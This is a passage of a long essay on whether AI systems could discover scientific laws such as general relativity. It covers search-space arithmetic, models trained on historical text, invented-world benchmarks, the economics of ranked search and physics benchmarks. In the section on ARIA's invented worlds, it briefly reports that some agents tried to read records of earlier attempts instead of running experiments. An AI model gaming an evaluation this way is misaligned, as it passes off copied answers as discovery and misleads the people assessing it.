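The second and third searches are beyond the roughly 400 bits that a computer made of the whole universe could search. The first looks easy only because mathematicians had already done most of the work. Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein had a use for it. Einstein had to learn it from a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, in 1912. Someone also has to choose to include curvature in the alphabet of a theory of gravity, and as with Kepler's distances and periods, that choice is worth more bits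 than the search that follows.

The commenters disagreed about whether general relativity is longer than Newton's theory. One defender of the claim argued that Newton's theory looks shorter to us only because we take flat space for granted, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find the two about equally simple. The physicist replied that Newton's theory takes fewer lines of code, and that a rule by which everything accelerates downwards at the same rate takes fewer still. The defender objected that a law can be short even if solving it is laborious, and that the length of simulation code reflects how easily a computer can work out the predictions, which is relevant to a speed prior.

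They came closest to agreement on conditional description length. The physicist granted that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light, electricity and special relativity (his 1905 theory, in which all steadily moving observers measure the same speed of light). A machine given only three frames of video would have none of this background.

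A theory that predicts pixels must also describe much more than gravity, including the camera, the planet, the apple, and how light gets from one to another. One commenter expected these additions to be far longer than the law of gravity itself. If so, an ideal reasoner might prefer a more complicated law that needed fewer additions. Another commenter thought a megabyte would cover them. That is 8 million bits, so even a law of 8,000 bits would be about a thousandth of the whole hypothesis.

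### What three frames can show

titotal argues against a strong reading of the claim, in which the machine would rate Newton's theory, and even Einstein's, as likely to be true. Merely writing the equations down proves little, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that.

A photograph contains millions of bits, and each informative bit can halve the number of candidate theories, so the amount of data is not the obstacle. But the bits must bear on the difference between the theories. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. titotal gives the example of a picture taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which is no more informative at 400 megapixels than at the resolution of an old toy camera. The two sides agree on this principle but disagree about whether an apple's fall contains any evidence of the right theory.

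According to Newton, two apples attract each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons, and each apple accelerates at about 2.7 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared. Alone in empty space, they would take about 30 hours to meet. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but the argument still holds with the correct figure.

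Three frames of ordinary video span a fifteenth of a second. In that time each apple, starting from rest, falls about 2 centimetres and moves towards the other by 6 × 10^(−14) metres, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, several billion times the pull of the other apple. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

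The video appears to be evidence against universal attraction, because the apples fall side by side without approaching each other. A constant force from the ground on everything could explain the video just as well, as could an unseen property of the apples, like electric charge, or a camera on board an accelerating spaceship.

Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture with about 10^25 times the mass of anything in it, and titotal thinks Occam's razor counts heavily against such an object. This part of the argument is weak, because 10^25 takes few symbols to write. One commenter added that anyone who had thought of attraction between masses would soon think of planets. But the rival explanations are at least as short as Newton's and predict the same three frames.

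The frames also can't show how gravity changes with distance. An apple that falls 2 centimetres gains about seven parts in a billion in weight because it is closer to the centre of the Earth. Under an inverse cube law, it would gain about ten parts in a billion, and no webcam could detect the difference. Some commenters replied that an inverse square is the natural choice in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. That is a good reason to give the inverse square a high prior, but it doesn't rely on anything in the footage of the apple.

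Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The best evidence in 1915 was the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. titotal gives the excess as 38 arcseconds a century, an early estimate. The usual figure is 43, which Einstein's formula also gives. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so astronomers needed generations of telescope observations to establish the discrepancy.

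The other classic test is the bending of starlight, by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the sun. Not every picture of the night sky would show this effect. If a webcam has a 60-degree view and 1,920 pixels across, for example, each pixel covers more than 110 arcseconds, which is more than 60 times the shift. Astronomers first measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and they looked for it because Einstein's theory had predicted it.

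One of the rival explanations is an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration, so a reasoner who took the spaceship seriously would have had the first idea of the theory. For the same reason, the reasoner could never learn from watching the apple whether the room was on a planet or in a spaceship.

titotal opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. The best reply in the comments was that a picture is also evidence about whatever produced it. Even a drawn apple suggests a world with plants, light and someone who wanted to show an apple, and a reasoner could ask which simple laws lead to such worlds. Several people thought that light was a better clue than the fall, because colours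 and shadows might lead to the laws of electromagnetism and from there to relativity. The physicist answered that a camera records only three colour values at each point, which is too little to reconstruct a spectrum.

The reply about the picture's origin may well be right for an ideal reasoner. But it involves simulating entire universes until some contain apples and cameras, so it can't help a searcher with limited computing power.

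### Training a machine on old texts

Einstein had much more to work with than a video. He knew two centuries of astronomy and mechanics, and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. A fairer test would give a machine the same knowledge. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes such a test, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity.

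The test's difficulty depends heavily on the cut-off year. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so a model with a 1911 cut-off could read it. A 1904 cut-off would make the test much harder, because it would also remove special relativity.

A more detailed protocol, the Einstein Test, appeared in May 2026. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles everything scientists knew before it. The system trains on this material and receives some guidance about the unsolved problems of the time. It may then ask for experiments, and a team supplies the results of any that were possible in that period. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

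Unlike the machine with the webcam, this system can request the measurement it needs. The initial guidance is a weak point because it could include hints that only hindsight would provide, which the proposal warns against. Singling out one puzzle from a thousand would give the system about ten bits of information. The proposal also leaves the limits on time and computing for later, but without them, passing the test would show little about how much of either a discovery requires.

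Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of the experiment. His GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text, nominally all from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, Hla then trained the model on physics texts, next on examples of good answers, and finally by rewarding it for explaining why certain observations did not fit the physics of the time. One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal in a way that the wave theory of light cannot explain.

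When presented with this effect, the model reportedly once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein to general relativity. The model failed most of the time, and it tended to imitate the phrases of old physics books without connecting the facts.

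Both the success and the failures are hard to grade. Hla knew which puzzles had turned out to matter and presented those. The rewards reflected a modern view of good reasoning, so they could pass on information about later physics. A reader who knows about light quanta will also recognise them in a vague phrase about pulses. The description gives a physics score of 0.58 without explaining the scale. The version it describes was saved when its test score peaked, which makes the result look better than a fresh test would.

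The standard version of the model was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version.

The failures may only show that the model is weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, gave grade-school science questions to several models trained on old texts. On the harder set of multiple-choice questions, the basic version of GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent right, about the same as guessing among four answers. Its failure to find relativity is therefore very little evidence of what a capable machine could do.

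The largest such model is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and it scored 35.6 per cent on the same questions. That text is too recent to test whether Talkie could find relativity, but the model can be tested on later inventions. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggest Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a 1935 helicopter patent and the photocopier.

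They also tested whether models trained on the old texts could learn to write Python from a few examples. The models solved only very simple problems. In one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its training texts contained nothing about computers, so it can't have copied the answer from them.

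### Old models leak, and strong models remember

Keeping later knowledge out of the models has proved difficult. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues carefully filtered the texts for a model with a 1913 cut-off, but it still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to periodicals that the archive had filed under the year the series began.

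Such leaks were rare. In their strictest test, none of the historical models correctly described more than 0.1 per cent of the events after its cut-off. But a single leaked page explaining general relativity would be enough to invalidate a test of whether a model could discover the theory. At 500 tokens, that page would be about a hundred-millionth of the 54 billion tokens in their collection.

The supply of old text also limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Much of this text comes from poor scans. With the same computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer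 transcription software makes fewer errors but tends to insert modern facts.

One could instead give a strong modern model a disguised version of the historical problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model of 20 billion parameters was given five episodes, three historical and two invented. In each, the model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted an existing description. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent when the researchers had replaced them, which is no better than guessing.

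Special relativity was the exception, because the model identified it every time from the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), whatever the names. Replacing the names can hide a discovery from a model trained on text about it, but not when the formula is this familiar. The experiment did not cover general relativity, the theory in Hassabis's proposal.

### Can a language model jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a better language model would also fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction.

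His main evidence is that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies of different composition fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory requires. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had no reason to rebuild the theory of space and time, and a system that looks for short descriptions might have added the planet instead.

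Einstein started from an imagined experience. In 1907 he realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he later pictured a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. Zahavy calls the step from such an experience to a new axiom a "jump". He thinks a machine would need a simulated world it could act in, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens.

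Zahavy concedes that a language model might detect that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, much as it detects a bug in a program. Zahavy also concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the field equation.

A theorem that the mathematician David Lovelock proved in 1971 supports this. Suppose the left side of the equation depends only on g_ik and its first two rates of change, and must be compatible with the conservation of energy and momentum. In four dimensions, these axioms leave only Einstein's expression, up to two constants. There is then almost nothing left to search, so nearly all the bits are in the axioms.

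Even with the right axioms, the searcher has to recognise the answer. In 1913 Grossmann wrote down nearly the right expression for the curvature, but he and Einstein rejected it because they wrongly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. This mistake delayed them by more than two years. Zahavy thinks that current systems could in principle find an error of this kind.

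The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is harder to defend, because a model gives every sentence some probability. "A freely falling observer feels no gravity" has seven words. If each takes about five bits, a model would produce the sentence about once in 34 billion tries, even without a helpful prompt. But it would have no basis for picking that sentence out of the 34 billion. No quick test could have shown in 1907 that the idea was worth pursuing, and Einstein needed eight years to work out its consequences. 张 similarly concludes that AI is getting better at finding patterns but is still poor at judging which problems deserve such persistence.

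A searcher can also get a signal from a contradiction between theories when the data show no errors. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly across any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that this conflict motivated Einstein but says that logic alone is not enough to choose the axioms that resolve it.

Particle physics offers some evidence that consistency can do more than that. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight episodes in which physicists introduced a new concept into the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them. In four of these, a theoretical argument preceded the experiment by years or decades. Physicists introduced the charm quark to cancel reactions that the theory would otherwise have predicted. They expected the Higgs boson, or something like it,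 because without it some calculated probabilities would have exceeded one. According to the paper, a main limit on automated physics is the lack of a formal theory in which to prove such arguments as theorems. The systems that proved the mathematical results of late 2026 have at least part of what is missing.

张 reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan has evidence for both sides. In a study published in 2025, he and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model learned to predict without finding that law, and produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. But AI Feynman recovers Newton's law from data by searching for formulas, so the study's result doesn't apply to all machines.

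Mullainathan also regards an AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture as a conceptual advance. The system introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding its answer by brute force. It still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which he contrasts with Einstein's leap.

### Finding the laws of invented worlds

Researchers can avoid the problem of memory by inventing laws that nobody has written about. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, published in June 2026 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, describes such a test. ARIA built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from the rules on Earth.

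A system named Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. Language models play separate roles in a loop:

1. An explorer makes the first observations.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them.
3. A director chooses one, or decides that the theory is complete.
4. A technician carries out the experiment, and the loop returns to the theorist.

A fifth role condenses the records when they get too long. After at most 24 hours, Albert has to submit its theory.

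Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every relationship with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. It found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds with either model, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and stronger models have come out since.

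These results show that language models can discover rules they cannot have read anywhere. But the scoring is generous. ARIA counts only the best of three runs in each world, so a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world completely on each run would appear to solve it about 70 per cent of the time. It also doesn't penalise wrong rules, which rewards theories that include many guesses. Because ARIA keeps the rules secret so that future models can't train on them, nobody outside can work out how many bits Albert found. Early on, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from each other.

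Proposing a hidden rule can be much harder than recognising it. In one experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the data contained a wave, sin 3x, that the existing theory left out. A language model proposed sin πx, sin 2πx, sin 3.7x and similar terms, but never sin 3x. When the researchers supplied sin 3x, the automatic check scored it 97 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for sin 2.9x. A scan of the frequencies from 0.1 to 10 in steps of 0.1 would have found sin 3x within 100 tests.

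Knowledge of real physics can also hinder discovery. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described the phenomena of three unfamiliar worlds in everyday language. In the first, force equals mass times velocity, so a body stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the rules from 10 to 12 observations, restate them precisely and use them to predict outcomes in new situations.

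| World | Trials in which the model passed |
|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 |

The length of the laws cannot explain the failures in the first world, because F = mv is as long as F = ma and a blind search would take about as long to reach either. But F = ma had appeared countless times in the models' training data, so they were like a searcher whose prior favours the wrong law. In Decay World, they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often calculated the amount with a formula from real physics. When Zhang asked the models to check their own work, they reported no error in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

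## Does the size of the hypothesis space limit the pace of science?

Faster computers extend a blind search only slightly, because each doubling of computing power lets it cover hypotheses just one bit longer. If computing power grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate for the largest AI training runs in the early 2020s, the search can cover hypotheses two bits longer each year.

A search that used 10^27 operations, about the scale of the largest training runs of the mid-2020s, could run 10^21 tests if each test took a million operations. That is enough to test every law about 70 bits long. If the number of available operations grew fourfold each year, the limit would rise to 100 bits after 15 years and to 150 bits after 40. After about 155 years, the search would need all of the 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe, and the limit would still be below 400 bits.

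People who expect science to slow down can use this arithmetic to argue that scientists find the short, obvious laws first and leave the longer ones for later. Each extra bit of length doubles the work, and no growth in computing can keep up for long. The argument holds only if discoveries are really getting harder to make and research is enough like a blind search for the doubling to apply.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

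The best-known evidence that discoveries are getting harder comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If the number of researchers rises and growth does not, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues found a decline in research productivity everywhere they looked. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the density of computer chips doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the fall in productivity as about 6.8 per cent a year. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) mentions crop yields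 and medicine as other examples.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, objects to treating steady percentage growth as normal. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add more than 30 million times as much density as the first, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity has risen nearly two-million-fold.

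If chip research had been a blind search, with each of the 25 doublings needing one more bit of searching than the one before, the work per doubling would also have grown more than 30 million times. It grew 18 times, or about four bits in four decades, so chip research got harder much more slowly than a blind search would have. The figures don't show how much of the increase comes from searching. Some of it may come from physical limits on the size of transistors, or from the extra years that newcomers need to learn what others already know.

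### Computations without a shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues for a different kind of limit in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*. Knowing the rule a system follows doesn't always make it possible to skip ahead to the result. For a planet on an elliptical orbit, a formula gives its position a thousand years from now without working through the years in between. But Wolfram thinks that for many other systems, the only way to learn what happens after a million steps is to carry out all of them. He calls this computational irreducibility. It follows from his principle that the computations in nature, brains and machines are at most equally sophisticated, so no AI can systematically outrun the systems it is trying to predict.

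In Wolfram's view, science is possible because even irreducible systems have "pockets" of reducibility, features that take little work to predict. There are infinitely many of these pockets, so scientists will always have more to discover, and some of it will take more computation than anyone has yet done.

Wolfram tested the idea on a neural network with about 800,000 parameters. He trained it on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, then had it continue new patterns. It continued the simple parts correctly but got the details of the complicated parts wrong. The network was tiny by today's standards, and its failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Wolfram's principle is also unproven.

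Even if he is right, the argument is mainly about working out what a known law implies. Finding the law may still be easy. The simplest cellular automata have only 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Anyone who sees the first few rows of Rule 30's pattern can work out the rule, yet nobody knows how to get the billionth row without computing the rows before it. Irreducibility lengthens a search only if each candidate has to run for a long time before anyone can compare it with data.

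Wolfram's discoveries show what blind search can do when the space is small enough to enumerate. He found Rule 30 in 1981 by running all the rules of its kind, and he also listed candidates to find the simplest universal Turing machine, which has two states and three colours. There are about three million machines of that size, so specifying one takes about 21.5 bits. In 2000 he found an axiom for logic with six operations; the simplest previously known had nine. He writes that he would never have come up with these by himself. Blind search can find such results because it isn't guided by wrong expectations about what a simple rule can do.

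### The best of many draws

In some economic models, a larger hypothesis space makes progress faster. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) combines two such models from the 1990s.

Martin Weitzman's 1998 model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n recipes. Jones repeats the comparison that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. A set with 80 jars and ten possible amounts of each would give 10^80 recipes, which is about the number of atoms. Weitzman concluded that an economy would never run out of possible ideas, and that growth would depend on how many it could afford to develop.

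Samuel Kortum's 1997 model treats ideas as random draws from a probability distribution. Each draw is a technique of a certain quality, and people use only the best technique they know. Progress therefore depends on the number of draws and on the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better.

Let T(z) be the probability that a single draw is better than z. After N draws, the quality Z of the best one is roughly the level that one draw in N exceeds:

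N · T(Z) ≈ 1

Jones proves an exact version of this for any continuous distribution. The chance that all N draws are no better than z is (1 − T(z))^N. When T(z) = m/N, this equals (1 − m/N)^N, which approaches e^(−m) as N grows. The probability that N · T(Z) is at least m therefore approaches e^(−m).

A Pareto distribution has a thick tail, T(z) = z^(−θ), so exceptional draws are fairly common, and the best of N draws is about N^(1/θ). For an exponential distribution, T(z) = e^(−z), and the best of N draws is only about ln N. The normal distribution has an even thinner tail.

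| Number of draws | Best draw, Pareto with θ = 3 | Best draw, exponential | Best draw, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 27.6 | 7.0 |

With the Pareto distribution, a thousand times as many draws always makes the best one ten times better, so exponential growth in research produces exponential growth in technology. Kortum argued that steady growth requires a distribution like this. With the exponential distribution, a thousand times as many draws adds only 6.9 to the best one. This is the two-bits-a-year problem again, because ln N is proportional to the number of bits searched. An economy that each year tests four times as many ideas as the year before improves by a fixed amount annually, so its percentage growth shrinks towards zero.

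Jones shows that combinations can solve this problem. If each possible recipe from n ingredients is a draw, the number of draws N is 2^n, so ln N is proportional to n. When the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, even if good recipes are exponentially rare.

However, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, call the model ingenious but point out that it depends on evaluating every recipe. Suppose the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year. An economy with 100 ingredients adds two in a year, which quadruples the number of recipes to test, in line with the assumed growth in computing. An economy with 1,000 ingredients adds 20, which multiplies the number of recipes by about a million.

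### Searching from a ranked list

Agrawal and colleagues model a searcher who can test only a small part of the list. A predictor, which may be a scientist's theory or an AI model, gives every combination a probability of success. The searcher ranks the combinations by this probability, tests them one at a time from the top, and stops at the first success.

Let q_z be the probability that the candidate in place z succeeds if all the earlier candidates have failed. Statisticians call q_z, as a function of z, a hazard function. In studies of survival, a hazard function gives the risk of dying at a certain age for someone who has lived that long.

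If a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, the searcher should continue as long as q_z is at least c. Let z* be the last place in the ranking where that is true. The hazard function then determines the rest:

- The chance of having no success after z tests is S(z) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z).
- The whole search succeeds with probability 1 − S(z*).
- The expected number of tests is 1 + S(1) + … + S(z* − 1), because the searcher makes each test only if all the earlier ones failed.
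- The expected profit is the probability of success minus c times the expected number of tests.

Suppose a test costs 0.05, or a twentieth of the prize, and compare two predictors.

| | First predictor | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of the top four candidates | 30%, 20%, 10%, 4% | 60%, 20%, 4%, 1% |
| Candidates worth testing | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of success | 50% | 68% |
| Expected number of tests | 2.3 | 1.4 |
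| Expected profit | 0.38 | 0.61 |

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Suppose the searcher will make up to the same number of tests as before, and the new predictor lowers the chance of still having no success after each test up to that limit. Then the search succeeds more often and takes fewer tests on average. A better predictor may also change how many candidates are worth testing, either by making more of them promising or by ruling more of them out, as in the table.

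A searcher should sometimes test a less probable candidate first. Suppose one candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 10 and another has a 50 per cent chance of being worth 2. Their average values are equal, but a searcher who needs only one success should start with the riskier one. If it succeeds, the search ends with the more valuable candidate, and if it fails, the safer one is still available. Weitzman proved a general form of this rule in 1979. A test may also be worth running because its data can improve the predictor for later searches.

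Even a rough ranking can save a lot of testing. If one of 10,000 candidates works, finding it by testing in random order takes about 5,000 tests on average. If the predictor puts the right candidate somewhere in the top 1 per cent, the search takes at most 100 tests and about 50 on average.

Occasional mistakes by the predictor add many tests, however. If it puts the right candidate in the top 1 per cent only four times out of five, and otherwise anywhere in the rest of the list, the average rises to about 1,050 tests. Nearly all of these come from the one search in five where the predictor is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues leave this problem out of their model by assuming that the predictor's probabilities are correct.

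Narrowing the search to the top 1 per cent of a ranked list saves 6.6 bits, however long the list is. For 10,000 candidates, that leaves only 100 to search, but for 2^100 candidates it leaves more than 2^93. In a hypothesis space that large, the predictor has to be right about many separate parts of the answer.

### The part that is left to search

The usual reply to the argument for a limit is that the raw size of the hypothesis space is the wrong measure. Knowledge shortens the description the searcher still has to find, and feedback on partial answers lets the search proceed piece by piece. The computer with a 70-bit budget could find the 600-bit version of general relativity if prior knowledge supplied 530 bits. It could also find it with no prior knowledge if a reliable signal confirmed each successive piece of up to 65 bits.

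This reply also implies that how easy an idea is to find depends on what people already know. Each discovery can make others easier to find, as the geometry of curved spaces did for relativity. If new knowledge shortens the remaining searches as fast as scientists use up the easy ones, the pace of discovery need not fall.

A defender of the limit can reply that nothing guarantees this. A rule like noisy parity gives no partial signals, and knowledge of other rules doesn't help find it. The dispute is therefore about how many undiscovered laws are like noisy parity. Nobody can measure that directly, because we can calculate how far earlier knowledge shortens a law's description only after someone has found the law.

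The evidence from mathematics supports the reply, since blind search could not have produced any of the long proofs of 2026. But a proof checker confirms every step of a proof within minutes or hours. In other fields a test can take years, so even a short list of candidates may take a long time to test.

### When each test takes years

A rough formula gives the time that testing takes:

total time = tests needed × time per test ÷ tests run in parallel

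The next table applies it to some invented but plausible cases.

| Kind of test | Tests needed | Time per test | Run in parallel | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof by computer | 1 million | 10 seconds | 1,000 | 3 hours |
| Laboratory test, random order | 5,000 | 1 day | 100 | 50 days |
| Laboratory test, good predictor | 100 | 1 day | 100 | 1 day |
| Clinical trial | 10 | 5 years | 5 | 10 years |
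| New particle collider | 1 | 20 years | 1 | 20 years |

Better predictions reduce the number of tests needed, and more laboratories let more of them run at once. Neither can bring the total time below the length of one test. If each test depends on the result of the one before, adding laboratories doesn't save time.

Agrawal and colleagues compare testing in parallel with testing one candidate at a time. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success. Either way, the chance of finding at least one that works is 89 per cent. Parallel testing always takes ten tests, while a searcher who tests one at a time can stop at the first success and needs 4.5 tests on average. But if each test takes five years, testing one at a time takes more than 22 years on average, and few companies would wait that long.

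Slow tests push researchers towards testing in parallel, while fast tests let them run one test at a time and learn from each result. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a field can get stuck with slow, parallel testing, because switching requires new equipment and a new way of organising the work. They see "self-driving" laboratories as a way out. In these, an AI model proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result improves the model before the next round. They also argue that better predictions make it more worthwhile to invest in testing, and that better testing makes it more worthwhile to invest in prediction.

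In a later paper, *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. They multiply the productivity of each stage, so an improvement at any stage raises the total. But some of these factors have a ceiling. Better designs, for example, raise the share of tests that succeed, but once nearly every test succeeds, only more or faster testing can raise output further.

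The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that growth is limited by whatever improves most slowly. Agrawal and colleagues report that in Jones and Tonetti's model, which treats tasks as links in a chain, automation raises output by only 4 per cent after 20 years and 19 per cent after 40, compared with steady growth. In a related calculation, Jones finds that automating all cognitive work without limit would raise output by just 50 per cent. Cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy. If it cost nothing, its resources could move to the other tasks, increasing the resources for those tasks by half.

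Some heads of AI companies expect much more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues note that such executives know the technology best but also benefit from optimism when they raise money.

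A tenfold acceleration is possible only if the steps that stay slow originally took up no more than a tenth of the time. If clinical trials take five of a drug's ten years, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. Better predictions can also help by raising the success rate of trials, since about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. If half of the drugs entering trials succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many new drugs, though each would still take five years to test.

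Biology has a great deal of data, which makes good predictors possible. Agrawal and colleagues contrast it with fundamental physics, which has few observations that existing theories fail to explain.

### Physics after the calculations

Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and biology, because physicists can check many of its calculations easily but need experiments to choose between theories. By the autumn of 2026, AI had become extremely good at the calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring fields much longer. In one example, the solver has to redo a five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions, which leads to equations that only a computer can solve.

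| System | Problems solved with web access | Problems solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra needed no hints, and its 50 attempts cost $116, or $2.33 each. Its score seemed lower at first, but the specialists rechecked several answers that differed from their own and found that their own were wrong. Each system attempted each problem only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

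The only problem that no system solved was an inverse problem, which gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. This is a small version of looking for a law behind data. Chandra and colleagues explain that the person who sets such a problem has an advantage, since they can start from the equation and calculate the curve. They admit that the solution involves some play on the wording. One slightly tricky problem is not much evidence, but they think more of the same kind could be constructed.

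Another recent benchmark gave lower scores. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published results and on working out what changes when the theoretical assumptions change. The models solved 49 to 68 per cent of the first set and, without tools, 19 to 74 per cent of the second. Even with tools, they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. Zhang and colleagues graded the steps of each solution, while Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so the scores are not directly comparable.

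Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. A calculation like this comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current systems are poor at changing direction in this way, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The group says that it can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

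Suvrat Raju, who helped to organise the benchmark, told the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans that physicists gave him the hardest problems they could and that he plans no second version (*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). Beyond these calculations there is only open research, which has no known answers to grade against.

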